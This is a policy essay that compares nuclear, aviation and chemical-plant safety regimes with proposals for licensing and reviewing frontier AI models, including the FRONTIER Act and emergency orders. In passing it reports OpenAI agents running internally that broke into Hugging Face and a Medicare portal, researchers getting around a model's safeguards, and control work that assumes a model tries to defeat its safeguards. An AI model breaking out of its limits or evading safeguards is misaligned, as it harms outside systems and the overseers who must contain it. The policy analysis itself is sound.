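The AEC had a motive for secrecy, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology before it could develop. The following year, a group of companies applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three to one,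 and the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report.

In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in that reactor and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release. Designers had added the plate as a safety measure, and nobody had listed this accident as a credible one.

Three Mile Island exposed a similar error on a larger scale. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but in this accident a valve stuck and the operators responded wrongly, as had happened at Davis-Besse. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks, but the NRC had not reorganised its rules around that finding. After the accident, the NRC paid much more attention to small failures and operator training.

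Regulators had planned for the wrong accident at Three Mile Island, but they had also required a containment building that worked whatever the cause, and it held. Walker and Wellock report that of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. This is a good reason for AI developers to put some effort into safeguards that limit harm without depending on a correct prediction of how it will start. For example, a limit on which systems an agent can reach depends much less on such a prediction than a filter that recognises known ways of asking for weapon designs.

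### What crashes taught, and what they did not

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US Department of Commerce the job of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. American airlines had about 51 fatal crashes in 1929, which killed 61 people. Crashes were frequent enough that officials could change a requirement after one and soon find out whether the change had helped. In 1931, for example, a wooden wing broke off a Fokker airliner in Kansas, killing all eight people on board. The department temporarily grounded the type and ordered inspections, and airlines moved more quickly to metal aircraft.

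Aircraft manufacturers had to submit drawings and strength calculations for each new design and show that the aircraft met the government's standards. Once officials had approved a design, the manufacturer could build many copies, so experience with one copy was evidence about the others. Almost every early power reactor, by contrast, had a different design.

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, showed the limits of that experience. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and the metal stretched slightly on every flight. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba. Engineers did not know why, but they made about 60 modifications to address possible causes, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

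Investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because of metal fatigue, in which small repeated loads gradually open a crack. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had survived about 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier used that section for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload had permanently stretched the metal at its weakest points, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft. The fatigue test therefore overestimated how long those aircraft would last.

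If an aircraft has a novel feature that the ordinary standards do not adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now writes "special conditions" for that design. These are extra requirements intended to make the new feature as safe as the ordinary rules would make a conventional one. The manufacturer must meet them before the FAA will certify the aircraft.

The FAA issued special conditions in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the aircraft, then let them fly again in April, although investigators had not established what started the failures. Boeing had by then put each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft.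 The Comet's engineers had also returned an aircraft to service without knowing the cause of its failures, but they had guessed at causes, whereas Boeing's box would contain a battery fire however it began.

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched US federal regulations for terms about assessing uncertainty. The FAA and the NRC both ranked at the 98th percentile of agencies. This shows that both regulators ask for such assessments, but the assessments can be badly wrong, as they were for the 787's batteries.

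Special conditions would be harder to write for AI. The FAA could concentrate on the 787's batteries because established standards already covered its wings, tyres and emergency exits, and also set the level of safety the batteries had to meet. An AI regulator has no such standards and no agreed level of safety for a new feature to match. It could still use part of the procedure by setting extra requirements when a developer adds a specific new feature, such as letting agents spend money without a person's approval.

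### Which substitutes for experience does AI have?

Cautious assumptions are the easiest to copy. Anthropic acted on one when it strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Researchers at Redwood Research go further and design safeguards assuming the model is trying to defeat them. A developer could also use the single-failure test from the maximum credible accident, switching off each safeguard in turn and measuring what attackers or the model could then do.

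AI lacks the ceiling on harm that engineers could calculate for a reactor from its power and how long it had run. An AI version of the maximum credible accident would therefore depend much more on judgement.

Keeping a model off the internet or restricting it to a few vetted users is the closest equivalent to building a reactor far from people, but it works more like containment, because somebody has to build the barrier correctly and keep it working. In 2026 a contractor gave models internet access by mistake and didn't notice that it had removed the barrier, whereas a reactor's owner could not have accidentally removed 17 miles of empty land.

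Reactor operators also raise the power in stages. After Three Mile Island, the NRC allowed some new plants to load fuel and run low-power tests before it granted them full-power licences. At 5% of full power, a reactor produces less heat and builds up less radioactive material in its core, so a mistake does less damage. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released four increasingly large versions of its GPT-2 language model over nine months.

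In most staged releases today, the developer instead gives the same model to more and more people. Fewer people can misuse it at first, but each of them can use its full abilities. A staged release also begins too late to cover a developer's internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents broke out. Developers could get closer to the nuclear practice by starting agents on short tasks with few permissions, and allowing longer tasks and more permissions only after each stage goes well.

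AI developers have an advantage over both older industries because they can test an exact copy of the model they will release. De Havilland's test section differed from the cabins in service, and the Idaho core was a sixteenth of the real length. Researchers can also train a copy of a model to hide bad behaviour and see whether their checks catch it. But as the Comet showed, a specimen's history can make its test results misleading. A model whose training included similar tests may pass for reasons that do not carry over to real use.

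The largest gap between reactors and AI is in known physics. In most water-cooled reactors, the chain reaction naturally slows as the core heats up. Reactor designers lacked a record of reactor accidents, but for some parts they could draw on more than 150 years of experience with ordinary boilers and pressure vessels, including an engineering code from 1915. AI developers can similarly draw on computer security to protect model weights, but they have much less to draw on when predicting a model's behaviour. They can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error in predicting text, but not which dangerous abilities will come with the improvement.

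Reactor regulators could also count uncertainty about a reactor's safety against the applicant. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues to apply this principle, which they call "affirmative safety", to AI. Developers would have to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set limits, so a gap in the evidence would count against release. A regulator can apply the principle without an accident record, but only if it has the power to refuse permission and is willing to use it. At Lagoona Beach, the AEC had that power and chose not to use it.

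## What is lost when no firm needs a licence to operate?

The Atomic Energy Commission could have stopped the reactor at Lagoona Beach because nobody could legally run a reactor without an operating licence from the commission. A regulator can refuse such a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI developer to hold one before it trains or releases a model. Some hazardous industries also write safety plans without needing a licence, so the lack of a licence requirement does not rule out using industrial safety plans as a precedent for AI, but it does change which industries are the right comparison.

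### What a licence adds to a plan

A licence requirement puts the burden of proving safety on the firm. An applicant for a reactor licence has to show that the plant would be safe, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the plant doesn't run. Where firms need no licence, an activity is legal until the regulator can show that it is dangerous, so a firm could sell a new AI model even if tests left experts evenly split on whether it was safe.

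A regulator can also attach conditions to a licence. American reactor licences include detailed operating limits. A typical one gives the operator 72 hours to repair a failed part of the emergency cooling system before it must start shutting the reactor down. The regulator can enforce this limit without proving that an accident is close. A similar condition for AI might let a developer run agents internally only while its monitoring is working.

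A firm that is refused a licence has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because the board lacked confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors' work. The owner presented the results of a large reinspection programme at new hearings and won the board's approval that October.

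Regulators can still license something dangerous. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with a flight control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. But the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 with no expiry date, and airlines could not fly it in the United States again until the agency approved Boeing's changes 20 months later.

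### Safety plans without licences

The industrial regimes differ in what a firm may do before the regulator agrees.

| Regime | May the firm start without the regulator's agreement? | How officials can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors | No | Refuse, suspend or revoke the licence |
| US airliner designs | No | Withhold or suspend the certificate, or ground the aircraft |
| UK offshore platforms | No | Reject or suspend the safety case |
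| EU Seveso sites | Yes, after the authority has reviewed the report | Prohibit operation if precautions are seriously deficient |
| US chemical process safety | Yes | Usually ask a court |
| Frontier AI under US state laws | Yes | No specific power |

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, and the FAA separately certifies the factory, each aircraft and the airline. Under the offshore regulations, it is illegal to operate without an accepted safety case, so acceptance works like a licence, although the regulations do not use that word for it.

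Seveso sites are in between. The authority must send the operator its conclusions on the safety report before a new upper-tier site starts up, but it can keep the site shut only if it finds a serious deficiency. So a site with a mediocre plan can open unless national law requires a separate permit.

American chemical plants need even less agreement from regulators, although many hold pollution permits. If a workplace inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer will not remove it, the Labor Department must ask a federal court for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders itself when going to court would be too slow, but these last at most 60 days unless the agency sues.

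Plans and licences are therefore separate tools. Plans did some good without licences under state toxic chemical laws, but a licence matters more when a plan identifies a step the firm would rather not take.

### What Washington can already do

Federal officials have influence over AI releases even without a licensing law. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. Hashim and colleagues argue that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing. They also report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

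The Commerce Department showed in June that it could also take a model off the market. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

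Export law exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review and sets no standard for how safe a model must be. American developers could therefore already lose permission to sell without the published criteria and hearings that usually come with a licence.

### The FRONTIER Act would license the checkers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has since published a revised version that Obernolte has not formally joined. The details here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

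The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
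| Very large | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers well-funded companies that sell little, which the $500 million revenue test in the state laws would miss. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

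Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current filing and payment of a fee. Failing to file costs $10,000 a day. But as with New York's filing, the bill states no power to reject a registration on safety grounds.

The licences go to independent verification organisations, which assess very large developers. To license one, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, it keeps the licence if it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored.

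At least every six months, a verifier must report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and its opinion goes to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report.

The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations or delay a release until the verifier is satisfied. Its penalties for this part, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures such as denying access or misleading the government. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, so it is unclear whether the rules could bind developers.

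An offshore verifier cannot stop a platform from operating either, but the offshore regulator must still accept the safety case. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement. Verification would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed.

### Orders that expire

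In place of the power to refuse a licence, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The state laws use the same harms as their test. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

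The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

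A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It ends sooner if seven days pass after the hearing decision without a final order. For instance, if the developer asked for a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary ruled on day 31, the order would lapse on day 38. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a dangerous model offline for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals:

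45 + 90 + 90 + 90 + 90 = 405 days

The Secretary would therefore have to justify four separate findings. If the Secretary could not justify one of them, the model could return even if the developer had never shown that it was safe. Under the FAA's order on the 737 MAX, by contrast, the aircraft could not return until it had been shown to be safe.

The orders would still be enforceable. Breaking one could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. Only a federal court in Washington could review a final order, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

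The word "imminent" is the difficulty, because a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could be dangerous without meeting that standard. A licensing authority could respond to the same evidence by requiring more tests before release.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could block a repeat of the June export controls if officials cited such a risk to justify it. Officials could still act for other reasons, such as ordinary trade policy.

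### The other proposals

Congress has enacted none of the competing bills. The bills differ most on who could stop a model and what that person would have to prove.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Permission needed before release? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce orders | No | July bill not passed; Trahan has revised it |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government could block some releases | Undecided | No agreement by late September |
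| Anthropic's draft | Court order, at Commerce's request | No | Leaked in October; Anthropic is rewriting part |
| Cantwell's principles | Undecided | Undecided | No bill text in October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security orders | No | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce could block release | Model must pass government tests | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval | **Yes** | New Senate bill |
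| June executive order | None known | Voluntary review | In operation |

Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating an AI safety bill in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). That would shift part of the burden of proof to the firm without creating a licence. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

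Anthropic's draft bill resembles the workplace rules for American chemical plants. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, and that no other agency would have the power to suspend one. Evaluators would register with the department but not need licences. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

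In June, Anthropic publicly proposed a system much closer to aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts that proposal with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier. OpenAI's plan would make a federal evaluation compulsory before release but would not let the evaluator block the model.

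The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their models down in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine developers that refuse up to $20 million a day. Rep. Lieu's office says the bill would also make companies report incidents and preserve forensic records. The bill could conflict with the July FRONTIER Act, which reserves such orders for the Secretary of Commerce unless another law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's provisions.

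Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI safety in October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide said that Congress would have to work out enforcement later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Until Congress does so, it is unclear whether a model that failed the standards could still go on sale.

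The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues judge that only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system.

This Congress has little time left, because any bill it has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing in late August for a September committee session on the act and wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*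 that a new law would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

### Why require a licence?

Licensing has been proposed in AI policy before. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A proposal that Sen. Blumenthal's office published that year would have granted licences only to developers with programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting.

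The best argument for requiring a licence is that developers know far more about their models than officials do. Under an emergency-order system, a developer that leaves out an awkward test result makes it harder for the government to act, whereas under a licensing system, a gap in the application delays the developer's product. Officials might still miss a well-hidden problem, but the developer would have less to gain from being vague.

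A regulator can also refuse a product more easily before anyone depends on it, when the main effect of caution is delay. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, every user lost access, including those the government did not want to restrict. An official considering a stop order has to weigh such disruption against a danger that may never appear.

But the licence would have to cover internal use as well as public release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running internally, so a licence needed only for public release would not have stopped them. Nuclear regulators license construction and operation, whether or not the owner sells any electricity. The equivalent for AI would be requiring a licence to run the most capable models at all, perhaps with lighter conditions for short tests on isolated computers.

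### Why a licence could go wrong

Industrial approvals can take years. NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the final rule certifying it in January 2023. Six years would be far too long for an AI model, though it may be tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades. Delay can also reduce safety, for instance if the people who need to repair software flaws have to wait for a model that finds them. A licensing law would need a firm deadline for decisions, and the agency would need enough staff to meet it.

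Licensing costs also fall more heavily on newcomers. Suppose an application cost $50 million. That would be 0.5% of the AI spending of a company that had spent $10 billion, but more than a third of the training cost for a company that had just spent $140 million to train its first model above 10^26 operations. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a possible "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier, whose effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

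The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring verification only of very large developers, but a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would escape it. A regulator could instead base the requirement on what the model can do and fund newcomers' reviews with fees on the largest firms.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. Officials who can refuse a licence could favour a friendly company, or use conditions to influence what a model tells people about politics. No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners may belong to one party, but this protection has limits, as President Trump's dismissal of a commissioner in June 2025 showed. The FRONTIER Act would have a single cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, issue its orders, though it would require written reasons and allow hearings and an appeal.

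June's export controls weaken this objection, because the government already had a way to shut a company out of its market. A licensing law with narrow criteria might give officials less freedom than they have now, if it also removed the other ways they can shut a company out.

The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody has agreed on what a developer would have to prove. Khan points out that evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Without a clear test, an agency could approve or refuse every application, and courts would struggle to correct it.

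The FRONTIER Act does propose a test, which its verifiers would apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This allows more danger than it may seem to. Imagine a model that would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a million deaths. If each life counted as $10 million, the expected loss would be:

1% × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

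The model would pass because its benefits are twice as large as its expected harm, even if its developer had turned down a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk. The British offshore standard would require that safeguard, because it costs a fiftieth of the $50 billion in expected harm it would prevent. A licensing law could adopt the offshore standard and require developers to take every reasonable precaution. Assessors can sometimes judge whether a developer has done so without knowing the total risk.

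The lack of criteria is therefore a reason to begin with narrow ones. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors using some numbers that were close to arbitrary. An AI agency could start with areas where engineers already know good practice, such as protecting model weights and isolating test systems. It would have much less basis for ruling on whether a model might deceive its developer.

### How much can other tools replace?

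An audit supplies information, as a licence application does, but it has no consequence unless the law attaches one. Congress could bar developers from releasing a model until a licensed verifier has given a satisfactory opinion, which would turn verification into a licence issued by a private body. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups instead asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Such standards can make a release illegal without requiring advance approval, but enforcement would then mostly begin after the developer had decided that it complied.

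Stop orders work best when harm develops slowly and officials learn of it early. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and a secretary cannot issue an order about an event nobody has reported. An order also does little once the damage is irreversible, so it cannot replace a check before the model runs.

The government can use procurement to set conditions for companies that sell to it. Cloud companies already need a security authorisation, known as FedRAMP, to sell many of their services to federal agencies, and OpenAI's blueprint includes a similar requirement for AI. This is effective when a company wants federal contracts, but another company could give up those contracts and sell the same model to everyone else. A purchasing rule also wouldn't necessarily cover models that a developer uses only internally.

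Liability makes developers pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it even if no official understands the model. One House Democrat floated a draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But a court normally acts only after someone has been harmed, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

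The closest substitute for a licence is a compulsory waiting period. A developer would notify the government before using or releasing a model, and could go ahead after a set time unless officials objected. Drug companies start human trials in the United States this way. They apply to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold, which it can do before any patient is in imminent danger.

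OpenAI's plan would make developers wait for a federal evaluation before releasing a model, but it would not let the evaluators block the release. Developers could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline, or even if they found a serious problem. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the evaluators' capacity.

Under American chemical law from the 1970s, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress judged this too weak and required the agency to decide what risks each new chemical posed before production could begin. Since then, reviews have often run well past 90 days, and manufacturers have complained about the delays.

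## Can plan reviews keep pace with model releases?

A plan review that overruns its 90-day deadline is a nuisance to a chemical manufacturer, but an AI developer could release several models in that time. Anthropic released three in 56 days in the autumn of 2025. Most industrial regulators require a full review of a safety plan only every five or ten years, but operators reopen their plans much more often in practice. Industrial regimes also have change triggers, which are rules that reopen a plan when the system changes, whatever the date.

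### Five years, ten years or sooner

| Safety plan | Longest gap between full reviews | What reopens it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| EU Seveso safety report | 5 years | A major accident, new safety knowledge, a significant modification |
| UK offshore safety case | 5 years | A material change, an order from the regulator |
| US process hazard analysis | 5 years | Any change except a like-for-like replacement has its own procedure |
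| UK nuclear safety case | Normally 10 years | Incidents, modifications, shorter reviews each year or at each planned shutdown |

The Seveso interval comes from *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), under which lessons from near misses count as new knowledge. The offshore interval is in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The American interval is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Those regulations also require chemical plants to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years.

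British nuclear licences require "periodic and systematic" reviews but don't say how many years apart they should be. *LC 15*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, gives ten years as an example for a full review. NEI Magazine reports that the regulator approved ten-year reviews for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B, two power stations that started up in 1976. The regulator also approved a separate safety case for the stations' most pressing problem, their ageing graphite cores.

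Operators use long reviews to find changes that nobody decided to make, such as corroding metal, spare parts going out of production and new knowledge about earthquakes. British nuclear operators must compare old plants with the standards for new ones, and ONR expects them to look at least ten years ahead. An operator that decides to make a change can't wait for the next review to assess it.

### How a chemical plant manages a change

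In March 1974, engineers at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor vessel from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. They drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor but did not calculate the forces it would have to withstand. The pipe gave way on 1 June, and the explosion killed 28 people. It was in place for only about two months, so a review held every five years would probably not have fallen within that time.

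The American rules for chemical plants now require a written procedure, called management of change, for this kind of work. It has five steps:

1. The plant decides whether the work is a "replacement in kind". Swapping a pump for an identical one is exempt, but fitting a more powerful pump is not.
2. Before making the change, the plant considers its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.
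3. It informs and trains the employees and contractors whose work will be affected.
4. It updates its safety information and operating procedures.
5. If the change is big enough to alter the safety information, staff carry out a final check before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment.

The plant does not need the regulator's permission at any stage, and a small change may take only hours to process. An AI developer could follow the same steps whenever it gives an agent new tools or sets up a new test environment. A final check of network connections might have caught the contractor's mistake that gave several models internet access in 2026.

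European rules also require operators to notify the regulator. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires a Seveso operator to inform the authority of its updated plan before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Offshore operators need approval for material changes, and they must also tell the regulator within 24 hours if they take measures because an activity has significantly raised the risk of a major accident.

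### Which reactor changes need permission

The rule in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, 10 CFR 50.59, lets American reactor operators make many changes without asking the NRC. The operator first checks whether a change affects how a part of the plant performs its function, or the analysis showing that it will. If so, the operator checks whether the change would alter the technical limits in its licence, which always requires permission. It then applies eight criteria and must get a licence amendment if the change meets any of them. The table groups the eight into five and gives a possible AI version of each.

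| The change would … | A comparable question about an AI model |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident or equipment failure more than minimally more likely | Is the model more likely to assist a known kind of attack, or a filter more likely to fail? |
| Make the consequences more than minimally worse | Could an attacker or an agent now do more damage? |
| Allow a new type of accident, or a failure with a new result | Could the model cause a kind of harm that the developer has not assessed? |
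| Exceed or alter the design limit of a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Does a safeguard now face more than its designers planned for? |
| Depart from the method of evaluation in the plant's safety analysis | Has the developer changed its tests or thresholds? |

An operator that decides a change does not need permission must write down why. It must also keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of each change at least every two years. eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, also covers changes to an operator's organisation. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to assess the effect of disbanding the team that monitors its agents.

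The test's weakness is that the operator applies it. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant, with hundreds more tubes than the old ones and other design changes. Edison asked the NRC to amend some licence limits but concluded that the redesign as a whole didn't need approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found premature wear in more than 3,000 others. The leak was too small to endanger the public, but neither reactor ran again.

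Small changes can also add up, as with successive AI models, because the operator compares each one with the plant as it stands after earlier changes. If "minimal" meant an increase of up to 10%, seven successive changes could nearly double the risk without any of them needing permission:

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

A periodic review against a fixed standard can catch this, so AI developers need one as well as change triggers.

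### The clocks in AI law

The AI rules also combine reviews at fixed intervals with reviews triggered by changes. The table compares California's SB 53 (using AGORA's copy of the text), the July version of the proposed FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
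|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days if "material" | Publish a justification within 30 days if "material" | Record how and why; give the AI Office access within 5 business days |
| Release of a new model | Public report by release | Public report by release | Full risk assessment before release |
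| Change to an existing model | New report if "substantially modified" | New report after a "substantial modification" | New assessment if the change undermines the last one |
| Internal use | Summary to the state every 3 months by default | Summary to the government every 3 months by default | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses |

A yearly review is five times as frequent as the one under the Seveso Directive. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so it doesn't need a full rewrite for every release, as long as the developer assesses each model separately.

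The EU code has the most detailed triggers for early review. A developer must reassess its framework early if, for example, it plans a material change in how it builds models, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, or a safeguard has become much less effective. The near miss can involve another company's similar model. Developers must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. These estimates give the AI Office some warning, which a review of existing models can't provide.

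The rules themselves can go out of date. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, published with the code, urged the Commission to set up a process for updating the safety chapter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

### How many models fit into one review?

A frontier developer's products can change quickly. Anthropic, for example, released seven models on six dates in 2025, according to its announcements. The last column gives the safety level Anthropic assigned to each model. Level 3 requires stronger safeguards than level 2.

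| Date in 2025 | Model | Days since previous launch | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 2 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 3 and 2 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 3 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 3 |
| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | 3 |

An annual review would cover seven Anthropic models, and a five-year review would cover 35 at the same pace. Anthropic launched two more in February 2026. OpenAI announced six main models in 2025 (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), which implies 30 in five years. The six exclude its open-weight models and versions that differed mainly in size, computing time or specialisation for coding.

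Developers would withdraw some models before their first review. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for outside developers in July 2025, less than five months after launching it. A five-year safety plan accepted in December 2020 would have described GPT-3, and the plan's first review would have been due after the release of GPT-5.2.

These figures rule out the industrial intervals, but they don't rule out checking every model. If each of Anthropic's six launches had needed the three months' notice that British offshore operators give before a material change, the regulator would have had an average of one and a half applications open at a time:

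6 launches × 3 months ÷ 12 months = 1.5

A small expert team could handle the reviews, even for several developers, but delay would be a bigger problem. Review might have delayed the release of Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 to January 2026, even though Anthropic had already judged that the model needed only the lower level of safeguards.

Reviewers could save time on related models. According to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a developer that proves its largest model safe has little extra to do for smaller related models with similar safeguards. This rule would suit the joint launch of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It would be riskier if a smaller model had different tools or weaker filters.

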